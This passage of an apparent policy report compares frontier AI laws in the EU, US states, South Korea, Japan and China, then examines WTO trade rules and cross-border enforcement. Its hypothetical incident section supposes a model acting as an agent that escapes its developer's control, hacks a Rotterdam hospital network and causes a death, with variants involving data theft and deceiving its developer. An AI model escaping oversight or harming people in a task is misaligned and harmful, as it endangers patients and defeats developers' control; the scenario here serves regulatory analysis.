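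These laws agree more on subjects than on details. More than half of the requirements in an earlier Digital Policy Alert comparison of eleven AI rulebooks concerned either compliance and transparency or design and testing, according to Global Trade Alert. Governments also combined rules from several policy areas to carry out each of the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Two countries can therefore endorse the same principle and give companies different duties. Counting requirements is not enough to determine how far laws agree, because a 72-hour reporting deadline and a 15-day one each count as one requirement.

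Other surveys also found wide variation. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) finds that the jurisdictions with the most AI laws, including the EU, China and the United States, differ significantly in approach. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) counts five jurisdictions that impose binding AI duties through amended laws or secondary legislation, with China the most extensive example, and four others, including Singapore, that have only voluntary schemes. *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023) finds that governments usually publish a national strategy or ethics policy before they legislate.

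### Shared definitions, risks and thresholds

The definition of AI is the clearest example of borrowing from international standards. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". OECD countries had agreed on almost the same wording in 2023, and California's SB 53 uses much of it too. A company can therefore expect similar answers under EU and California law about whether its product counts as AI. South Korea and Japan wrote their own definitions, which refer to human intellectual abilities.

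Lawmakers have also settled on similar dangers. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, the three capabilities in paragraph (2) of the sample rule. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation. Both texts rely on safety frameworks written by developers, which sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish. According to SB 53's opening findings, major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. California thus turned an international promise by companies into a legal duty, although no international text required it to.

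AI laws set different computing thresholds, and no international standard establishes which is better. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is powerful enough for its strictest rules. California, New York and South Korea use 10²⁶, the number in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed only the EU's threshold.

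### How the EU AI Act uses standards

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Under Article 40, companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to conform to the requirements those standards cover. The article also requires the people who write these standards to take into account existing international standards that are consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests.

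ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The European standards committee therefore wrote its own standard for quality management. China, by contrast, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard with the same content. A company that works in both markets may have to reconcile two largely overlapping management standards.

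The European standards were also late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first finished standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

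In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules that depended on those standards, so delays by expert committees in effect held up rules that elected lawmakers had already passed. The National Law Review reports that rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, attributes a heavier than expected compliance burden partly to the late standards.

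The postponement did not cover frontier models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

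A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed, or will cross, the 10²⁵ threshold. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. When training methods improve, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

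Developers of models above the threshold, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must keep the model secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The fine for a breach can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test a model itself or order a developer to withdraw it from the market.

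Article 55 requires developers to use standardised test methods that reflect the state of the art, but no harmonised standard for these models exists. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Without a request, it also cannot write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. As adopted in 2024, that article allows them only after the Commission has requested standards and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate.

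### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU has filled this gap with a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Article 56 of the AI Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the first companies to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

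A developer can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. A company that does not follow the Code must show compliance by other adequate means. Signing therefore gives a company a clearer way to show compliance, but does not protect it if the AI Office finds that its tests were poor.

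The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, with two main exceptions. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception lets a release go ahead despite a shortage of evaluators, which would stop it under paragraph (1) of the sample rule. The EU's approach gives the least protection when a model has capabilities so new that few outsiders know how to test for them.

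The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

Campaigners doubt that the AI Office can check what developers tell it. In November 2026, three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their criticism applies especially to the notification rule, because the AI Office may never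 notice a developer that understates its training computation.

More than half of the national AI laws and bills since 2021 mapped in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) apply the EU's AI Act. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that Italy, for example, issued a decree in September 2026 to implement provisions on liability.

### California, New York and Illinois

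SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most direct reference to international standards in American frontier AI law. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not name a standard or require the developer to meet one. A developer could write that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for record-keeping and its own tests for everything else.

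The reference still matters because the state enforces whatever framework a large developer writes. If a company promises in its framework to follow the measurement network's guidance on automated tests, it has in effect incorporated that guidance into the law that applies to it. Two competitors could therefore be held to different standards under the same statute.

SB 53 also requires California's technology department to consider similar thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, which affects the law's scope. The legislature then decides whether to adopt the changes.

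New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, but its reporting deadline is shorter. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

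Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Unlike the test in paragraph (1) of the sample rule, which takes place before release, an annual audit could leave a model released in February unexamined until December. But annual auditors can also check whether the company kept its promises after a release, which is impossible with a single test before it.

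### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. OneTrust's *Where AI Regulation Is Heading in 2026* lists the Act's duties on transparency, risk assessment, human oversight and documentation, particularly for high-impact and large-scale systems. Developers of the largest systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree limits these duties to systems that meet a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology and can widely affect people's lives, safety or rights.

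The Act does not require an independent evaluator for these systems. The government supports voluntary testing and certification, and the Act provides for cooperation with international standards bodies. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry's power to investigate and order corrections probably matters more to a frontier developer than the fine. In August 2026, South Korea adopted AI ethics principles.

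Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, refers to international rules more explicitly than the other laws. It requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the purpose of international norms and to take part in making those norms. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process, so it helped write guidance that it can apply at home. Companies must make an effort to use AI properly and cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice.

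However, Japan's Act has no fines, so the government can adjust its guidelines whenever international practice changes, without asking parliament for new penalties or worrying that a vague rule will lead to an unfair fine. This works well if developers value the government's good opinion, but it would do little about a developer that released an untested model and ignored the ministry's advice.

### China's binding rules and national standards

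China has no single AI statute comparable to the EU's. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes several sets of rules, overseen by the Cyberspace Administration, that focus on lawful data, labelling and the protection of minors. The most relevant are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

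The detail comes from national standards such as GB/T 45654, which has applied since November 2025 and sets numerical pass marks. In one test, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two other tests use at least 300 questions each. In the first, the service must refuse at least 95% of questions it should not answer. In the second, which limits excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5% of questions it should answer.

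The code "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but regulators use this one when they decide on registration, so a provider can hardly ignore it. China has published a test with a score that companies must reach, which the European standards bodies have not yet done for general-purpose models.

The tests measure something different from the sample rule, though. Many of the risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. A service can answer 15 out of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That error rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but not for nerve gas recipes, where even one that works is too many. Providers can assess their own services, although regulators may run their own tests before registration.

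Catastrophic risks appear mainly in guidance. Buza and Yönt Gökcen record that China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The previous version already discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but the framework does not itself impose penalties. China can make standards compulsory, and its standard for labelling AI-generated content has been mandatory since September 2025, but its standard for frontier risks is still advisory.

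### The laws compared with the sample rule

| Law | Whom it covers | Threshold | Is outside testing compulsory? | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rule | Any developer releasing a frontier model in the country | Dangerous capability | Yes, before release | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Left to each country |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers placing general-purpose models on the EU market | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Only under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | No fixed period in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
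| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest systems | 10²⁶ operations and two further conditions | No | None fixed in the Act | 30 million won |
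| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Companies that develop or use AI | None | No | None | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services in mainland China | Ability to influence public opinion, for assessment and registration | Assessment is compulsory, but the provider may do it | None specific to AI; 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Depends on the law breached; up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

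None of these laws contains the central requirement of the sample rule, an independent evaluation of every sufficiently capable model before release. The EU's Code comes closest for developers that have signed it. China has the strictest requirements before release, but it allows self-assessment, and the assessments mostly cover other dangers.

The penalties also differ enormously. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation (0.005% of turnover) in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea. A company deciding whether to delay a profitable release would have a financial reason to take the European rule seriously but very little reason to fear the other two fines. The power to stop a release, which both the EU and China have, may be a stronger deterrent than any of these fines.

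### One incident under three laws

Suppose a Californian developer sells a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has signed the EU's Code and earns more than $500 million a year. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that the model, working as an agent for a customer, has escaped the developer's control and broken into a hospital network in Rotterdam. Doctors lose access to patient records for two days, and a patient dies as a result.

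| Authority | Reason to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI office | Loss of control that caused a death | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| European AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 March |
| European AI Office | Death | Thursday 11 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control that caused a death | Tuesday 16 March |

If the agent were still active in other hospitals, California would require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. If the damage in Rotterdam were irreversible, the EU's two-day deadline would apply. Otherwise, the developer could meet every deadline in the table with one document finished by Thursday morning.

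The contents would be compatible too. The Code requires the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model involved and the developer's response. California requires the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could add California's items to the European report in a few lines. It would still have to send the report to three authorities, because none of the three laws accepts a report filed under another. California's substitution clause covers only federal rules.

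Suppose instead that a criminal customer had directed the attack and the model had followed instructions. The developer should still report to Brussels, because the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. In California, however, there would have been no loss of control, so the developer would have to report the death only if it were part of a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's definition is similar, so the European authority could be the only one of the three to learn of the attack from the developer.

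Suppose the agent had instead copied the patient records and left without hurting anyone. The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, and a leak of medical records could also infringe the fundamental right to data protection. California would probably not require a report unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under paragraph (4) of the sample rule, the result would depend on whether the break-in "nearly" caused serious injury, for example because the agent had been about to shut down equipment in intensive care.

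Whether the law applies also depends on when in a model's life the incident happens. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exclusion, like the research exemption in the Council of Europe's convention, covers an unplanned escape from a laboratory test. The AI Office could answer that the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout a model's development, as it does under the Code. SB 53 is clearer because it covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find there.

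This uncertainty has mattered in practice since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, according to Uuk. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

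Developers can deal with different deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Different definitions are a more serious problem for governments, because a regulator in Sacramento may never receive a report warning of an attack in Rotterdam. A shared definition of an incident would therefore help more than a shared deadline, and each legislature could adopt that definition by amending a few lines of its existing law.

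## What trade rules demand of national AI standards

Adopting a shared definition also strengthens a government's position under trade law, which favours national rules based on international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers agreements among more than 160 members, including the United States, China and the EU. The main agreements date from the 1990s and do not mention AI. They let each member decide how much risk to accept, but limit how it may treat foreign suppliers and how much it may restrict trade.

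### The rules for products

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory requirements for products and the procedures for checking that products meet them. It would cover the sample rule if a country applied that rule to household robots that carry a frontier model.

| Article | What it requires | Effect on the robot rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Treat imports no less favourably than like products from home or from any other country | Foreign and domestic robots need the same evaluation |
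| 2.2 | Restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security | The country may have to accept a cheaper test that protects people equally well |
| 2.4 | Use relevant international standards as a basis, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate | Evaluators start from the international test method, if one exists |
| 2.5 | Presume that a rule in accordance with such standards, and with a listed objective, is not an unnecessary obstacle | A foreign government has more difficulty proving that the rule is too strict |

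The presumption in Article 2.5 does not excuse discrimination. A country that copied an ISO test word for word but applied it only to imports would still breach Article 2.1.

If no relevant international standard exists, a country may write its own rule, but if the rule could significantly affect trade, the country must notify other members of the draft and consider their comments. The WTO's TBT Committee recommends allowing 60 days for comments, and members have agreed that producers should normally have at least six months to adapt before a rule takes effect. A regulator that wanted to adopt a new hacking test published on 1 September 2027 would finish consulting at the end of October and could not normally apply the test until May 2028. The regulator could shorten either period by showing an urgent safety or security problem, and it would often have to do so to keep up with frontier models.

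### What counts as an international standard

A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for preserved fish of one species, found mainly off Europe. Peru sold a related Pacific species. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body set up by two UN agencies, let sellers call that fish sardines if they added a qualifying word, such as "Pacific". Peru won its WTO case against the regulation, and the Appellate Body decided the appeal in *European Communities* (2002).

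The EU argued that only a few countries had approved the Codex standard, according to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*, but the WTO still ruled against its regulation. According to the legal database InforMEA, a standard can qualify as an international standard even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus.

The judges also considered when a country may depart from a standard because it is "ineffective" or "inappropriate". According to Japan's trade ministry, METI (2003), the panel that first heard the case took "ineffective" to refer to the result and "inappropriate" to the nature of the means. The EU said its consumers understood "sardines" to mean the European species, but a label reading "Pacific sardines" would have told them what they were buying. On appeal, the judges put the burden of proof on the complaining country, and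 Peru met it. With AI, a complainant would have to show that an international hacking test was still effective, which would be difficult if every new model could solve its tasks.

*Tuna II* shows how a text can fail to qualify as a relevant international standard. The United States denied its "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets, as Mexico's fleet did in the eastern Pacific. Mexico relied on a regional agreement that allowed the label if no dolphin died or suffered serious injury. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2012) held that this did not qualify, because a country could join the agreement only by invitation, while the TBT Agreement requires an international body to be open to all WTO members. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, points out that the ruling was lenient in other ways, since a body need not be a formal organisation and may have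 issued only one standard.

The United States still lost under Article 2.1, because its rules were strict about Mexico's fishing method but did not adequately address harm to dolphins from other methods elsewhere. It later tightened the rules for other fleets and won the final ruling in 2018. A country accused of discriminatory AI testing could likewise respond by testing more models.

An ISO standard would very probably qualify, but it also has to be relevant. ISO/IEC 42001 would not be relevant to a rule on testing for cyberattack capability, because it prescribes no tests. Singapore's project on testing generative AI is still a draft, so a country could hardly be required to use it yet.

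A UN framework convention would be open enough, but if it contained only general duties, it would give a regulator no product requirements to use. A technical annex with test methods would be a better candidate for an international standard if every WTO member could take part in writing it.

The Call for Control also lacks detail. It calls for testing without specifying a test, so a country could not base one on it. Its small number of signatories would not be decisive after *Sardines*, and other countries may still join. The ten-member measurement network has detailed guidance on automated tests, but the network would probably fail the openness requirement unless any WTO member could join. If ISO adopted the guidance through its own procedure, governments would have a much stronger claim to the presumption in Article 2.5.

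### When a model is a service

Most people use frontier models over the internet, and the TBT Agreement excludes services, which fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* describes the classification of generative AI as unresolved but argues against treating it generally as a good. Without waiting for this to be settled, the EU notified its draft AI Act to other members under the TBT Agreement in 2021, although much of the Act applies to online services.

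| How the model reaches its user | Agreement likely to apply | Role of international standards |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in an imported robot | TBT Agreement | A required basis for national rules, with exceptions |
| As weights on an imported drive | Probably the TBT Agreement | The same |
| As weights downloaded from abroad | Disputed | Depends on the classification |
| Through online access to the developer's servers | GATS | In sectors the country has opened, following them helps it defend its rules |

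A robot controlled by a model on a foreign server could fall under both agreements, because the Appellate Body accepted in a 1997 case about bananas that one measure can affect both goods and services. How downloaded weights are classified may now affect tariffs as well as safety rules. Members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that moratorium has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

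GATS gives governments more freedom. A member must generally treat services from all other members equally, but it must treat foreign suppliers no less favorably than its own only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any limits it wrote there. In her thesis on AI policies under trade law, Soprana concludes that policies affecting trade in services are subject to both the general obligations and these specific commitments.

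Many countries opened "computer and related services" to foreign suppliers in the 1990s, and those commitments may cover chatbots even though the countries could not have foreseen them. In a case brought by Antigua, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that the United States had opened its market to online gambling through a vague entry on "other recreational services". It treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. A testing requirement is not a quota, but a country that had opened the relevant sector and then banned all models hosted abroad would face the same objection.

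### The sample rule with and without a waiver

Suppose a country has opened its computer services sector and applies the sample rule to every developer. Almost all the models above the threshold may be foreign, because few countries have a frontier developer. That alone would not prove discrimination, since a domestic model with the same capabilities would need the same evaluation. But if the national authority approved only local evaluators, foreign developers might wait longer and foreign testing firms would lose business. Accepting competent evaluations from abroad would reduce both problems and make the rule less restrictive.

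If a WTO panel found unequal treatment, the country could rely on the general exceptions in GATS, which allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to maintain public order when a serious threat exists. The country would have to show that its rule was necessary. For rules on products, Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement instead requires the complainant to show that the rule restricts trade too much. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, which uses a medical AI system and an insurance one as examples, finds that WTO law leaves governments room to insist on "locally responsible" AI. The sample rule should be allowed if it is applied equally.

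Now suppose parliament adds this sentence:

> Paragraph (1) does not apply to a developer with its headquarters in this country.

A standard that treats foreign AI worse than domestic AI would plainly breach Article 2.1 if it covered robots. If it covered online access, it would breach the country's commitment to treat foreign suppliers equally. The safety exception would be very unlikely to help, because a domestic model that can attack a hospital is as dangerous as a foreign one. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the judges that it needed its ban to protect public morals, but failed to show that the ban also applied to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races.

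A country that never opened the sector could lawfully keep the waiver for online models, but it generally could not grant the waiver to one friendly country and refuse it to another. This gap in the law is odd because the waiver would make the country less safe.

Governments can also discriminate without naming any country. In 2012 the United States lost a case over its ban on clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, because the ban exempted menthol cigarettes, most of which were American. A revenue threshold that happened to exempt every domestic developer could face a similar challenge.

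A government might invoke national security instead. GATS and the main agreement on goods both let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States says that each country may judge this for itself. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel disagreed and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. An ordinary rule on product releases would be hard to justify on that ground. Both agreements also protect action that a state takes to meet its UN Charter obligations on peace and security. If the Security Council ordered states to test frontier models, this exception would protect their testing laws from trade complaints too.

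### Demands for source code

Many recent trade agreements have digital chapters that go further than WTO law. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to the source code of another party's software, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software there. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. The clause protects developers from governments that would pass their secrets to local competitors.

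An evaluator can run a model under paragraph (3) of the sample rule without seeing the model's source code. Weights are not instructions written by programmers, so they probably fall outside the ban on demanding source code, although a developer could argue that they contain an algorithm. The rule could conflict with the ban if an evaluator used its right to records to demand the training code. The exception for regulators conducting specific investigations would hardly apply, because the evaluator is private and every new model must undergo the check. Canada could avoid most of the risk by letting evaluators test the running model while its national authority kept the power to demand code when the results looked suspicious.

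The United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule at the WTO in October 2023, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic regulation. The e-commerce agreement that came out of those talks has no such rule. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have also questioned the agreement's status in the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The source-code limits a country faces therefore depend on the wording of the bilateral and regional agreements it has joined. ECIPE's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* uses a database that separates legally enforceable digital-trade provisions from the rest. A parliament should make the same distinction before it assumes that a clause restricts it.

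### Weak courts and strong tariffs

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused, as it had 101 times before. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the US complaint that the Appellate Body created new rights and obligations. Panels still issue rulings, but a losing country can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the appeal.

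Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, call this arrangement an increasingly important stopgap and expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years. A Chinese complaint about a European AI rule could therefore reach a final decision, but an American complaint might not, because the United States does not take part in the arrangement.

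Most objections to a testing rule would probably come up first in the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee. It discussed 79 trade concerns in November, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The committee cannot strike down a law, but its discussions give governments a chance to correct a badly drafted one before anyone brings a formal dispute.

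Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States act without the WTO, by investigating foreign practices that burden American commerce, including services, and responding with tariffs. On 21 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted an investigation of two EU laws on digital markets and online services. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under one of those laws. 冯 (2026) reported in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* that President Trump then announced a Section 301 investigation and threatened substantial tariffs.

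That dispute was about competition in search and app stores, not AI safety. But the Commission can also fine developers under the AI Act, and most of the largest developers are American, so such a fine could easily provoke the same response. An adviser quoted by 冯 warned that the tariffs might hit European exporters with little connection to technology. Brazil already faces additional US duties of 25% and 12.5% after two Section 301 investigations, one of which partly concerned its digital trade policies. Brazil has asked for a WTO panel, but even if it wins, the United States could appeal and leave the duties in place.

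A government that adopts the sample rule therefore has to prepare for American pressure that WTO law may not stop. The EU can threaten retaliatory tariffs, but a single American tariff could cost a small exporting country more than its testing law is worth. Treating foreign and domestic companies equally and using recognised test methods would weaken the claim that the law targets American companies. If many countries adopted the same rule, the United States would have to impose tariffs on all of them or explain why it had singled one out.

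## How far a country can enforce its standard against foreign developers

American tariffs could make a testing law expensive for the country that passes it. Even without tariffs, the country may be unable to collect a fine from a developer that has no office, staff or bank account there. International law gives states much more freedom to make rules about events abroad than to enforce those rules abroad.

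### The *Lotus* case and the limits of jurisdiction

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner for what he did on a foreign ship unless a rule of international law allowed it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote, after the judges split six to six.

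The court held that states may apply their laws to people and events abroad unless international law forbids it. It also held that, without permission, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey, but it could not have sent police to arrest him in Marseille.

International law still firmly bans states from enforcing their laws abroad. States also have less freedom to make rules than they once did, because governments now usually expect a state to have a real connection with the conduct it regulates. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct within its borders, including a foreign company's sales to local users. The nationality principle covers its own citizens and companies wherever they act, and the effects principle covers foreign conduct that causes substantial harm at home.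 In a 2017 case about the chip maker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can reach foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

An AI agent's attack on a Dutch hospital would easily meet that test, but the possibility that an untested model in California will escape is a much weaker basis for a Dutch law.

### What a small country can do about four kinds of foreign model

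Suppose Barbados passes the sample rule and the developer is American.

| The model | What Barbados can inspect | What it can order | Whom it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to users in Barbados | The model and its records, as a condition of sale | An end to sales, and blocking by local internet providers | The developer, through local assets or a representative |
| Published as open weights | The weights, without anyone's permission | Local hosts and businesses to stop offering it | Local hosts and users, but the developer only if it has assets or staff there |
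| Used only in its developer's offices abroad | Nothing, unless the developer or its home state agrees | Nothing it can enforce directly | The developer, but only by restricting its other products |
| Never offered in Barbados but harmful there | The damaged computers and local network records | Local providers to block the attack and preserve evidence | Anyone responsible whose money or person comes within reach |

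### A model sold in the country

Barbados has the most influence over a developer that wants to sell there. It can refuse to let the model onto the market without an evaluation, and it can require somebody in the country to answer for the developer:

> (9) A developer without an office in this country must appoint a representative here before release. The representative must respond to the authority's orders and is jointly liable for any fine.

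The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. Brazil has combined such a duty with blocking and seizure. In August 2024 its Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and defied court orders. The court also took about 18 million reais from the accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controlled. The court restored access in October, after X appointed a representative and paid its fines. But X stood to lose roughly 20 million users in Brazil, and making one company pay another's fines is legally contentious.

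Fines are much weaker against a company with no assets the country can seize. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

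A country can block a service even if the company denies that local law applies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores that week. Determined users can often get around such blocks by connecting through another country.

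Banning a model from government use is simpler, because the government controls its own purchases and computers. Australia ordered DeepSeek off government devices in February 2025. Such a ban protects government data but leaves private hospitals and banks free to use the model.

### Open weights

Barbados could test an open-weight model without the developer's help, since an evaluator could download it. But by the time a test found a problem, it might be too late to recall the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also points out that users can bypass the model's built-in safeguards through further training.

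The law would also have to define "release in this country" for a file that anyone can download. Meta's licence for some of its 2024 Llama models denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. A developer could use similar wording to argue that it had not released its model in Barbados, although the licence would not stop a criminal there from downloading it.

Regulators can instead target the companies that make open-weight models easy to use. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one possible chokepoint. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would therefore use it through a hosting company, which Barbados could fine if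 the company operated there. A foreign host would be as hard to reach as the developer, and smaller models need far fewer chips, so people could more easily run them without a host.

The United States has not solved the problem of enforcing its standard against foreign developers either. Its voluntary framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese models. Lawfare describes a US debate over whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions.

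### A model used only inside its developer's offices

If a developer lets only its own staff in California use a model, it has not released the model in Barbados, and paragraph (1) does not apply. The Barbadian parliament could extend the rule to such models, but Barbadian inspectors could not enter the California office.

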